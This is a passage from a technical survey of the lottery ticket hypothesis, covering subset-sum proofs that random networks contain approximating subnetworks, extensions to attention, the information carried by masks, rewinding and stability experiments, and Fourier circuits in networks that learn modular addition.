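*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) showed that far fewer random weights are enough if the mask keeps several for each target weight and the network adds them up. In the simplest version, an input x reaches the output through n parallel connections with random weights a₁ to aₙ, so the output is (a₁ + … + aₙ)x. If a mask keeps only some of the connections, the output is x times the sum of their weights. Copying a target weight w then means finding the subset of a₁ to aₙ whose sum equals w or comes closest to it, which is known as the subset-sum problem.

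Suppose that w is 0.44 and that the ten random weights are

0.613, −0.872, 0.348, −0.137, 0.926, −0.415, 0.781, −0.559, 0.094, −0.268.

The closest single weight is 0.348, which misses the target by 0.092. But each of the ten weights can be kept or removed, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 subsets. The best subset keeps three weights, and their sum, 0.613 + 0.094 − 0.268 = 0.439, misses by 0.001.

This didn't require especially lucky numbers. The 1,024 sums range from −2.251 to 2.762 and are densest in the middle, where the average gap is about 0.002. An eleventh random weight would double the number of sums and nearly halve the gaps. By this rough estimate, getting the error down to one in a million takes a little over twenty random weights if they can be added together, but about a million if a single weight has to be that close.

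Copying a whole network requires a good subset for each of its weights, so the list should work for every target, not just 0.44. George Lueker proved in 1998 that on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers are enough to come within ε of every target between −0.5 and 0.5 at once, with high probability. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, adapt a simpler proof that shows where the logarithm comes from. The proof tracks the set of targets in the range that are within reach, meaning that some subset's sum comes within ε of them. A new random number X adds a copy of this set shifted by X, because any target z is now within reach if z − X was. Part of the copy overlaps the old set or falls outside the range, but on average each new number still enlarges the set by at least an eighth until half the range is within reach,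 and then shrinks the remaining part by at least an eighth. These changes compound, so the number of random numbers needed to cover the range is proportional to log(1/ε).

A version of the result for weights stored with limited precision, as in real computers, allows exact copies as well as approximate ones. In experiments with whole numbers between −M and M, exact sums took about 1.5 log M random numbers.

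### From one weight to a whole network

Real networks have ReLUs, and each hidden unit has random weights on both its incoming and outgoing connections. Pensia and colleagues account for both complications in four steps.

1. **One connection.** A hidden unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b contributes b · ReLU(ax). When a and x are both positive, this equals abx, so the unit acts as a connection of weight ab. The mask keeps units with positive a whose products add up to about w, and these handle positive inputs. A second group of units, with negative a, handles negative inputs in the same way.
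2. **One unit.** A target unit has d incoming weights. The mask divides the hidden units into d blocks and cuts connections so that each block receives only one input. Each block then copies one weight.
3. **One layer.** The other units in the target layer need different weights, but they can share the same hidden units, because each hidden unit has a separate random connection to every unit in the next layer. The mask chooses a different subset of these connections for each. This sharing keeps the required width roughly proportional to d instead of d².
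4. **The whole network.** The same construction copies each layer in turn. It uses two random layers for every target layer, which is why the random network has to be twice as deep. Errors add up across weights and layers, so each weight must be more accurate than ε, by a factor that depends on d and l.

The products ab are not evenly spread, since small ones are more common, but Pensia and colleagues show that Lueker's theorem still applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network of depth 2l and width C · d · log(d²l/min(ε, δ)), where C is a constant, has a mask for *every* target of width d and depth l that brings it within ε of that target. For fixed ε and δ, the random network has to be wider than the target by a factor of order log(dl). In the example with three layers of 100 units, the required width falls from about 10^18 to about 1,500 times C.

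The theorem assumes that no weight matrix in the target lengthens its input and that the random weights are uniform between −1 and 1. Other distributions, such as the normal, also work. Subset-sum proofs of this kind gave no guarantee about how many weights the mask would keep. Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei (2024) provided one in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by working out how many random numbers are needed when the subset must have a fixed size.

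### The extension to transformers

Early theorems covered fully connected networks, and later ones covered convolutional networks and some related architectures. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended them to attention. An attention head multiplies each position's activations by a query matrix and a key matrix. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much information passes between them.

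A mask on a single random matrix cannot in general reproduce an arbitrary matrix. But a target head's query and key matrices affect its attention scores only through their product, so a random head has to approximate only that one matrix. Its masked query and key matrices can together approximate the product, by the same subset-sum argument used for two random layers. The value and output matrices, which determine what information passes, form a second pair. For a target with H heads and inputs of dimension d, each random head needs on the order of d log(Hd^(3/2)) dimensions, and the network needs no extra layers. The guarantee does not weaken as the input sequence gets longer.

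The theorem has several conditions that practical models don't meet. It covers only transformers without normalization layers, but nearly all language models have them. It also assumes that inputs have bounded size and that the target matrices don't lengthen any input. The random query and key weights must come from a range n^(1/4) times wider than the range for the other weights, where n is the dimension of the random head. In a transformer with many blocks, the required width can grow with the square of the number of blocks. GPT-2 small is 768 units wide and has 64 dimensions per head, but even for a single attention layer of that size, the formula gives roughly 22,000 dimensions per head for an error of 0.01, times an unspecified constant.

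Otsuka and colleagues tested the theorem on a single head that estimated how fast a point moves around a circle. The error fell much as the theorem predicts, following roughly 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), so it halved with about every twelve extra dimensions. They also ran edge-popup on randomly initialized GPT-2 models. Giving the query and key weights the wider range from the theorem lowered the loss, and the best range was close to the theoretical one in every model.

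### The information in the mask

None of these theorems depends on what the target network does. A different mask on the ten random weights above gives −0.872 + 0.348 − 0.137 + 0.781 − 0.559 = −0.439, so the list can approximate −0.44 as closely as it approximates 0.44. The same is true of whole networks. Reversing the signs of a dog detector's output weights produces a network that gives dogs its lowest scores, and a random network wide enough to contain every detector of that size also contains every reversed one. Pensia and colleagues' guarantee covers all targets of the given size, including networks that label photographs nonsensically and ones that behave deceptively. The existence of a suitable mask therefore cannot explain why training arrives at a good network instead of a bad one.

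The choice of mask singles out the dog detector. Ten yes-or-no choices carry ten bits of information. Specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 also takes about ten bits, because the range contains 1,000 intervals of width 0.002. So the mask in the example holds about as much information as the weight it reproduces.

Pensia and colleagues used this kind of counting to prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the logarithmic factor is essentially the smallest possible. A network with m weights has at most 2^m subnetworks. To come within ε of every d × d matrix that never lengthens its input, it needs at least about (1/(2ε))^(d²) different subnetworks, so m must be at least about d² log₂(1/(2ε)). For ε = 0.001, that is at least about nine random weights for each target weight.

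The count also limits what Ramanujan and colleagues' random Wide ResNet-50 could contain. A mask on its 69 million weights holds at most 69 million bits, about three for each of ResNet-34's 21.8 million weights. That is too few for the network to contain a close copy of every possible ResNet-34. It did contain a subnetwork as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, but many different networks label photographs equally well, and edge-popup only had to find one.

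A mask can carry a full bit per weight only if it keeps about half of the weights. If it keeps a share q, the maximum is q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits per original weight. Keeping 5% gives a maximum of 0.29 bits, or almost six bits for each weight that survives. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) count the information a mask holds about the training data as extra parameters. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, a sparse network can fit noisy examples with a smooth function only if the number of surviving weights plus the information in the mask is large enough. They suggest that this is why winning tickets exist but nobody can find them quickly. Iterative magnitude pruning trains the full network and so puts a lot of information about the data into the mask, while pruning at initialization puts in very little. The theorem doesn't establish how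 much information real masks hold, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The theorems also depend on masks that cut individual connections. Malach and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, a mask that can delete only whole units is no more powerful than training the output weights and leaving the random hidden units as they are. Other researchers had shown that such models cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit. If a random network contained working detectors, deleting the units around them should be enough to isolate them. The stronger theorems work because the mask removes some of a unit's connections, which changes what the unit responds to.

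### Parallel connections and the number of subnetworks

In Wentworth's network of identical parallel connections, a mask builds each weight from powers of two, as in binary. Orseau and colleagues used much the same method to prove their own logarithmic theorem, at about the same time as Pensia and colleagues proved theirs. They draw random weights from a distribution in which small values are common, so that some will lie close to each of a series of shrinking fractions. The mask then keeps the fractions that add up to the target weight. The fractions are powers of 2/3 instead of 1/2, which leaves some slack for random weights that are slightly off. The random weights need to cover a good range of sizes, but they don't have to be related to the target.

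The theorems also confirm Abram Demski's point that the number of subnetworks can offset the rarity of any one circuit. If a circuit has N weights and each takes b bits to specify, there are 2^(bN) possible circuits, and a random network needs only a modest multiple of bN weights to have enough subnetworks for all of them. But knowing that a network contains every small circuit as a subnetwork doesn't help us predict which one training will produce.

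### Why gradient descent need not find the subnetwork

The ten random weights can also illustrate ordinary training. With no mask, they add up to 0.511, and the output depends only on that total. Suppose fitting the training data requires a total of 0.44. A small change to any weight has the same effect on the output, so all ten have the same gradient. Gradient descent therefore lowers each by 0.0071, which fits the data without deleting any weights or singling out the three that add up to 0.439. In a real network, the gradients differ from weight to weight, but they still reflect the errors of the whole network, which is why Wentworth doubted that SGD would find a hidden subnetwork.

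Finding the right mask is fairly easy when the target weights are already known. Pensia and colleagues trained a network to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST, then approximated each of its 397,000 weights with the sum of a subset of about 21 random numbers. The copy had the same accuracy, and the calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale took about 33 minutes to solve enough subset-sum problems for a network with 25 million 8-bit weights, the size of ResNet-50. But these calculations require the target weights, which someone would first have to find by ordinary training.

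Without a known target, the search can be intractable. Malach and colleagues point out that a method that always found the best mask efficiently could also efficiently learn any small network with one hidden layer, which theorists believe is impossible in general. This result concerns the worst case, where training weights is just as hard, yet training weights works well on photographs and text. So the result doesn't prove that gradient descent misses these subnetworks, but the existence theorems give no reason to expect that it finds them.

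Good masks also seem to be rare. When Christopherson and colleagues kept a random 10% of an untrained network's weights, its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 8.9%, about chance. SNIP and GraSP, two methods that choose a mask from the network's gradients at initialization, reached 9.5% and 11.3%, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup. This is a harsh test of SNIP and GraSP, which were designed for networks that are trained after pruning. But *No Free Prune* reports that, in earlier comparisons, such methods barely outperformed random pruning even with that training.

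## Whether winning tickets exist at initialization in larger networks

The existence theorems are about subnetworks that work without any weight training. Winning tickets still need training, and whether larger networks contain them at initialization is an experimental question. Iterative magnitude pruning found winning tickets in LeNet and small convolutional networks, but Frankle and Carbin had trouble finding them in two deeper networks. On larger networks and harder tasks, the method mostly fails unless researchers reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

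### Failed replications

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that a ticket's initial weights helped only at a low learning rate. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, pruned them in one round, and retrained each subnetwork from either its initial weights or new random ones. The table shows each subnetwork's test accuracy.

| Network and share of weights deleted | Rate 0.1, original weights | Rate 0.1, new weights | Rate 0.01, original weights | Rate 0.01, new weights |
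|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 80% | 93.74% | 93.72% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 93.18% | 93.05% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 91.83% | 91.69% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 88.75% | 88.59% | 87.76% | 87.20% |

At the usual learning rate of 0.1, accuracy was at most 0.16 points higher with the original weights than with new ones, which is about as much as it varied between runs. At 0.01, it was 0.6 to 1.2 points higher. But in every comparison, new weights trained at the higher rate beat the original weights trained at the lower one, so the original values helped only at a learning rate that gave lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed whole filters (the units of a convolutional layer) instead of single weights, the original values didn't help at either rate.

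On ImageNet, however, random weights did worse than trained ones. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights pruned reached 76.1% accuracy when training continued from its trained weights, about the same as the full network. Starting from new random weights, it reached 73.7%, or 74.9% with longer training. These results left open whether the original initial weights would do better than new random ones.

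Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for winning tickets in ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Transformer for machine translation. They deleted between 50% and 98% of the weights and repeated each experiment with several masks and several training runs per mask. No subnetwork retrained from the start, with either its original initial weights or new ones, did as well as a network pruned during training. Doubling the training time helped the subnetworks with new weights but did not close the gap, which grew as more weights were deleted. Gale and colleagues thought their results probably differed from Frankle and Carbin's because their tasks were harder and their models larger.

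Nearly all the evidence for winning tickets came from magnitude pruning, so its failure in larger networks removes the main reason to believe that they exist there. They may still exist, because magnitude pruning is only one search method. Edge-popup, a different method, has found good subnetworks in a random Wide ResNet-50.

### Rewinding

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argued that researchers had been resetting the weights too far back. In their method, called rewinding, they trained the full network for k steps, saved its weights θₖ, and finished training. They then deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values in θₖ instead of their initial values in θ₀, and trained the subnetwork for the remaining steps.

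A small amount of training before the rewind point made a large difference. Frankle and Carbin had found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate in a network they called Resnet-18 (a later paper corrected this to ResNet-20), but rewinding to step 500 gave subnetworks that were more accurate than the full network. For VGG-19, rewinding to step 100 was enough. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with 70% of its weights removed if the remaining weights were reset to their values 4.4% of the way through training. Inception-v3 could also lose 70% of its weights, with rewinding to 3.5%.

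Frankle and colleagues revised the hypothesis to fit these results. Suppose the full network reaches accuracy a in T steps, and let θₖ be its weights after step k. The revised hypothesis is that, for some k much smaller than T, there is a mask m that removes most of the weights and leaves a subnetwork m ⊙ θₖ that can be trained to accuracy a or better within another T − k steps. Setting k = 0 gives the original hypothesis. The change matters because θₖ, unlike the random θ₀, already depends on the training data. In later work, the same researchers called rewound subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets" because they don't start from the initial weights.

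They also tested whether a subnetwork trained alone reaches the same weights as it does inside the full network, which Daniel Filan had doubted. In LeNet, with 10.7% of the weights left, the two sets of trained weights were 48.1 apart for a winning ticket and 75.7 apart for a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each layer. The winning ticket came closer to its weights in the full network but did not reach them. In Resnet-18 at the usual learning rate, where the method found no winning tickets, the distances were 54.4 and 53.4, so the pruned subnetwork was no closer than a random one.

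### The instability test

The distance between two networks' weights is hard to interpret, because the networks can be far apart and still lie in the same broad region of low error. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) therefore also examines the error along the straight line between the two networks' weights.

1. Train a network for k steps.
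2. Make two copies, and finish training each with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations, such as crops.
3. Draw a straight line in weight space from one trained copy to the other. At 30 evenly spaced points on it, measure the error of the network with those weights.
4. Take the highest error on the line and subtract the average error of the two copies. If the difference is below two percentage points, the network is stable at step k.

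For ResNet-20 with k = 0, both copies misclassify about 8% of the test images, but the error between them rises to about 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten categories. The same random weights led to two separate solutions because the copies saw the images in different orders. For LeNet, by contrast, the error between the copies rises by less than one percentage point even when they separate at initialization.

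Frankle and colleagues ran the test on full networks and heavily pruned subnetworks, and recorded when the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy. The percentages in the table are shares of total training.

| Network and dataset | Full network becomes stable | Pruned subnetwork becomes stable and matches the full network |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | At initialization | At initialization |
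| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) | About step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | About step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) | About epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) | About epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Networks that separate later have less time to drift apart, but this doesn't seem to explain the trend. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 gave nearly identical results when the copies trained for the full number of steps regardless of k.

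When reset to their initial weights, the pruned subnetworks of the four larger networks ended 2.4 to 3.2 points below full accuracy, and they did about as well with new random weights. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 73.7% with the original weights, 73.4% with new weights and 73.1% with a random mask. Lowering the learning rate or adding warmup made the subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stable at initialization. They then matched the full networks trained the same way, though this training made the full networks less accurate. In every case, the subnetworks matched the full network if and only if they were stable.

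The link between instability and failure holds only when pruning is severe. A ResNet-20 with more than 80% of its weights left can match the full network even if it is pruned at random, and so can a VGG-16 with more than 16.8% left. Frankle and colleagues don't show that instability causes the failures, but their results explain why studies of small and large networks had disagreed. The initial weights largely determine which region of the loss landscape training will reach in LeNet, but not in ResNet-50.

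### What the mask adds

The mask is computed from weights at the end of training, yet it helps a network train from weights near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied why in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Holding the pruned weights at zero confines training to a slice of weight space. After each round of pruning and retraining, they measured error along the straight line in weight space between the previous round's trained network and the new one. With rewinding, and once the networks were fairly sparse, they found no error barrier on this line as long as the new subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy. A barrier appeared when pruning began to fail. A successful mask therefore picks out a slice that passes through the low-error region where the previous network ended up, and training within the slice leads back to that region.

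Training finds the region because it is already robust to changes in the weights at the rewind point. Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in random directions, by the same distance that pruning moves them, and training still ended in the same region whenever pruning worked, so the mask doesn't have to preserve a precise arrangement of early weights.

The same geometry explains why pruning takes many rounds. Near a solution, the loss rises slowly in some directions and steeply in others. If λᵢ measures how steeply it curves in direction i, then an acceptable increase in loss, ε, lets the weights move a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) that way. Deleting weights moves the network a distance R from the solution. For a network with D weights left before the round, a random slice through the new position reaches the low-error region only if the number of weights still free is more than about

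D − Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²).

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with 900 flat directions where r = 3R and 100 steep ones where r = R/3. Each flat direction contributes 0.9 to the sum and each steep one 0.1, for a total of 820, so about 180 weights must remain. Deleting more weights moves the network further, and if R doubles as a result, the sum drops to about 626 and 374 weights must remain. It is safer to prune a little, retrain and prune again, and retraining also produces new small weights to delete. Paul and colleagues measured the curvature of real networks and found that the formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted because small weights tend to lie along flat directions.

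Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned network they came from. They retrained a LeNet5 ticket with 5% of the network's weights, reset to initialization, and a ResNet-50 ticket with 20%, rewound to early in training. In both cases, they found no error barrier between the retrained ticket and the original pruned network. They did find a barrier between the pruned network and subnetworks trained with the same mask from new random weights.

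The tickets' predictions were similar too. The retrained ResNet-50 tickets disagreed with the original pruned network on 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for subnetworks with new random weights and 16.2% for networks trained and pruned independently. Averaging the outputs of five tickets improved accuracy by only about half a point, compared with 2.9 points for the subnetworks with new weights, which made more varied mistakes.

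This result supports Daniel Kokotajlo's side of the argument with Filan in one respect, because a ticket trained alone tends to return to much the same solution. The full network may even reach that solution too. Paul and colleagues had found a barrier on ImageNet between the networks from the earliest and latest successful rounds. But in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that such barriers can arise because mixing two networks' weights shrinks the variation in their activations. After correcting for this, they found only a small barrier between the full network and a subnetwork with 10% of its weights.

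However, finding the mask required training the full network. A ticket that relearns a known solution is poor evidence that the random weights already contained it. Evci and colleagues also compared predictions, not circuits, and networks that behave similarly can differ internally, as Bebchuk and Shavit found with their retrained tickets.

### Signs from a trained network

Zhou and colleagues found that small tickets trained about as well when only the signs of their initial weights were kept. *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) used the signs from the end of training instead. Its method prunes a network in rounds without resetting the weights, records which weights survive and their signs, and then gives each survivor a new random magnitude.

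At first this worked badly. Oh and colleagues traced the problem to the few trained parameters in the normalization layers. If these parameters kept their trained values, the new network did about as well as the pruned one. If they were also reset to their initial values, the signs barely helped. So during the pruning runs, the researchers replaced the normalization parameters on every pass through the network with a random mixture of their current and initial values, so that the rest of the network would learn to work with either.

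With this change, a mask with signs could be moved to any random initialization. The table shows the ImageNet results for subnetworks that all start with weights of random magnitude.

| Network | Full network | Share of weights kept | Signs from ordinary pruning | Signs from the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 27% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 14% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
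| MobileNetV2 | 69.4% | 41% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 59.6% | 21% | 57.5% | 59.2% |

These are probably the closest results to a winning ticket at initialization in large image networks, but they count against the idea that winning tickets depend on lucky initial weights. A random weight has the required sign only half of the time, so the method flips the signs of about half of the surviving weights, and the result is not strictly a subnetwork of the original random network. The method works from any random initialization. A mask that keeps 14% of the weights can hold up to about 4.2 bits per surviving weight, and the sign adds one more. All of these bits come from a trained network, and none depends on the new network's initial weights.

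By contrast, Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that in their logical networks the ticket is the mask together with its initial values, because those values start close to the patterns that training completes. Both conclusions may be right, since a ticket could need its initial values when there is no other source of information about the weights, but not when a trained network supplies their signs.

### Moving a mask to another initialization

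Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A mask made for one random network may therefore fail in another simply because the units have different roles. Adnan and colleagues' smallest example is a network with two weights, where the mask (1, 0) keeps the first. If a different initialization leads training to rely on the second weight, the right mask is (0, 1).

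To test this, they trained two full networks, A and B, from different random weights and pruned A to get a mask. They then paired each unit in A with the unit in B whose activations were most similar, rearranged the mask to match this pairing, and applied it to B's weights from early in training. The accuracies with 90% of the weights deleted were as follows.

| Network and dataset | A's mask on B, unchanged | A's mask on B, rearranged | A's mask on A |
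|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet20 (four times as wide), CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 72.5% | 75.4% |

Rearranging the mask closed about 30% of the gap. It worked better in wider networks, where the pairing is more accurate. On ImageNet it gained nearly two points at high levels of pruning, but the rearranged masks still performed well below the ticket in its own network.

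A mask evidently encodes some information that is common to networks with different random weights, while the random weights influence which unit performs which function, as the strong form of the constructive view predicts. The rest of the gap could come from errors in the pairing or real differences between the two solutions. Five networks with rearranged masks did make more varied predictions than five retrained tickets, and averaging those predictions gave higher accuracy (91.75% compared with 91.43% on CIFAR-10), even though each network was less accurate on its own.

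The method also can't identify a ticket before training, because pairing the units requires both networks to be fully trained. Neither the rearranged masks nor the original tickets worked well when the weights were reset to their initial values.

### Many tickets and the share of weights in each layer

A random network doesn't seem to have just one winning ticket, since repeated magnitude pruning from the same initial weights produces masks that only partly overlap. If VGG-16 can match its full accuracy with a random mask that keeps a fifth of its weights, the number of adequate subnetworks is extremely large. Luck can only be part of the explanation for the much smaller subnetworks that random masks fail to produce.

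Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, asked whether the individual connections in a mask matter. On CIFAR-10, they pruned VGG19 and ResNet32 once each and reset both networks to initialization.

They first corrupted the data used to find the mask, with random labels and scrambled pixels, then trained the resulting subnetwork on the real images. Accuracy did not drop. It also did not drop when they shuffled the mask within each layer, which kept the number of surviving weights but destroyed the pattern of connections. Finally, they skipped the search, used a simple rule to set how many weights to keep in each layer, and deleted the rest at random. With 90% of the weights gone, a random VGG19 subnetwork reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for both the magnitude-pruned ticket and the full network.

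Liu and colleagues found that in VGG networks, masks from magnitude pruning did better than masks that deleted the same share of weights from every layer. But a network built from only the average pattern of deletions in each group of layers did as well as the real mask. In ResNets, magnitude pruning deleted nearly the same share from every layer, and its masks often did no better than uniform ones.

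Tickets may be more than a good allocation of weights between layers. Su and colleagues used standard training recipes and reset the weights to initialization, and Frankle and colleagues showed in their 2019 paper that these conditions matter. The random masks in that paper had the same share of weights in each layer as the pruned ones.

| Network | Pruned mask | Random mask, same share in each layer |
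|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Resnet-18, usual learning rate | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Resnet-18, warmup | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| VGG-19, usual learning rate | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| VGG-19, warmup | 92.4% | 90.3% |

The share of connections kept in each layer accounts for the whole result where magnitude pruning finds no winning tickets, but where it does find them, it also matters which connections are kept. Su and colleagues also found one method that passed their checks, which retrains subnetworks from partly trained weights. Once the weights are partly trained, how well the mask works appears to depend on the data and on exactly which connections it keeps.

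### What a few hundred steps of training add

Rewinding works but resetting to initialization does not, so the first few hundred steps must supply something the random weights lack. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) varied only the data used for those steps. With all the data, 400 steps were enough for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 800 for larger ResNets on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a similar dataset.

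In the experiments with half as many steps, a small random subset of the images prepared the network at least as well as the whole dataset did. For CIFAR-100, the subset was 4.1% of the images, or about 20 per category. The easiest images, those for which networks' predictions come closest to the correct label early in training, did better still. Using only them gave the full benefit in half the usual number of steps. The hardest images made the starting point worse.

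When Paul and colleagues randomized 10% or 50% of the labels, early training on random subsets of the images no longer worked well, but early training on the easiest images still did. They also describe earlier work in which a much longer period of training without labels could replace this phase. So the early steps probably provide something fairly general, such as simple visual features or a smoother region of weight space to start from. If they completed the beginnings of particular circuits, the harder images would probably be useful too, though the experiments didn't look at circuits.

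Some of the improvement from rewinding may come from the lower starting loss rather than from tickets. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) allowed the weights to move only within a random slice of weight space. Training almost always failed when the slice had fewer dimensions than a sharp threshold, and almost always succeeded above it. The threshold was lower when the starting loss was lower. A few hundred steps of ordinary training reduce the loss, so a network should then need fewer free weights to finish training, whichever ones they are. This can't explain all of the improvement, because pruned masks still beat random ones after rewinding.

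### Transformers and language

The experiments with rewinding, signs and rearranged masks all used image classifiers. The main negative result for language comes from Gale and colleagues, who reset a Transformer's weights to initialization. Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020) later applied the rewound version of the hypothesis to the same architecture in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*. Neither study concerns a large language model trained from scratch on general text. Such models differ from ResNets in architecture, data and usually the number of times they are trained on each example, so the points in training at which ResNets become stable can't be assumed to apply to them.

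### Whether early tickets still support selection

Defenders of the lottery ticket hypothesis can reply that only the timing needs to change. If a matching subnetwork exists after 0.8% of training, then the winning subnetwork is determined slightly later than Frankle and Carbin thought, and the remaining 99% of training works on a subnetwork that is already there. The revised hypothesis can be read this way, and the instability test gives this reading some support, since from an early point onward the order of the images no longer affects which region the network reaches.

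But the early phase is longer than the percentages make it look. ResNet-20 trains on 128 images per step, so by step 500 it has processed 64,000 images, more than the 50,000 in its training set. In its early phase, ResNet-50 goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images five times. The matching subnetworks therefore appear during or after the first few epochs, when Fort and colleagues saw the kernel change fastest, so they are weak evidence of what was in the random weights.

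ResNet-50 poses a further problem. Its pruned subnetwork is stable from about epoch 5, but the full network isn't stable until epoch 18. Two copies of the full network trained separately from epoch 5 can still end up in different regions, while copies of the subnetwork reliably end up in the same one. The full network therefore cannot already have settled on the subnetwork's solution at epoch 5. The mask narrows the possibilities, and researchers obtained it by training the full network to the end and looking at which weights had become large.

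A weaker version of the reply is still plausible. After a short period of training, some subnetworks can be trained the rest of the way much more successfully than others, and full training may well build on them. Training would then first construct partly trained candidates and later select among them. Showing this would require identifying the favored subnetwork from the early weights alone and then finding that full training relies on it. The rewinding experiments don't show this, because their masks always came from a completed run.

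## Modular addition: which frequencies a network learns, and why

The lottery ticket conjecture is hard to test partly because nobody can list the candidate subnetworks before training. Networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face) avoid this problem. Researchers know that the trained circuit consists of waves of different frequencies, and they can measure the strength of each wave in the random initial weights. They can then check whether the trained network uses the waves that started out strongest.

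### Addition as rotation

If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, adding b modulo p is a rotation by b's angle, because a full turn returns to the same point. The numbers can go around the circle in different orders. On the circle with frequency k, the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/p, so each number is k places further round than the one before. When p is an odd prime, there are (p − 1)/2 such circles, because k and p − k give mirror images of the same one.

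*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer uses a few frequencies k and carries out the first three steps below for each one, where w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding table turns a and b into the coordinates of two points on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
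2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these coordinates and combine the products into the coordinates of the sum. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

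A single frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. If the network also uses the frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52, all with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

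The transformer used those five frequencies out of a possible 56. Removing any one of them from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

Four other random seeds led to the same method with different frequencies, three or four per run. Over the five runs, only frequencies 31, 42 and 52 came up twice, about as many repeats as one would expect from random choice. The task gives no reason to prefer any frequency, because multiplying every number by the same constant turns one frequency's circle into another's and leaves the rules of addition unchanged. The choice must therefore depend on chance, such as the random initial weights or which sums are in the training set.

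### Waves in the random weights

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by a group at Yale, traces the choice of frequencies to the random initial weights in a simpler network without attention. The network adds modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies, and has one layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has an input weight θ[j] for each of the 23 numbers and an output weight ξ[j] for each of the 23 possible answers. Given inputs x and y, the neuron applies its activation function to θ[x] + θ[y].

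Any list of 23 numbers is exactly equal to a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency:

θ[j] = α₀ + α₁cos(w₁j + φ₁) + … + α₁₁cos(w₁₁j + φ₁₁)

Here α is a wave's magnitude and φ is its phase, or how far the wave is shifted along the row of numbers. The output weights likewise have magnitudes β and phases ψ. Every neuron therefore contains every frequency before training, as does any other list of 23 numbers.

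After training, each neuron has one large frequency and almost nothing of the other ten. Its output phase is also twice its input phase. To see why, suppose that the neuron's activation function squares its input and that only one frequency is left. Up to a constant factor, the neuron's activation is then

(cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ))² = 2cos²(w(x − y)/2) · [1 + cos(w(x + y) + 2φ)].

Squaring produces the wave in x + y that the task requires, but it also doubles the phase. When the output weights multiply this wave by cos(wj + ψ), the product includes a term proportional to cos(w(x + y − j) + 2φ − ψ). That term peaks at the correct answer, j = x + y, only if ψ = 2φ. If ψ and 2φ differ by half a turn, the neuron lowers the correct answer's score.

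### How one frequency wins

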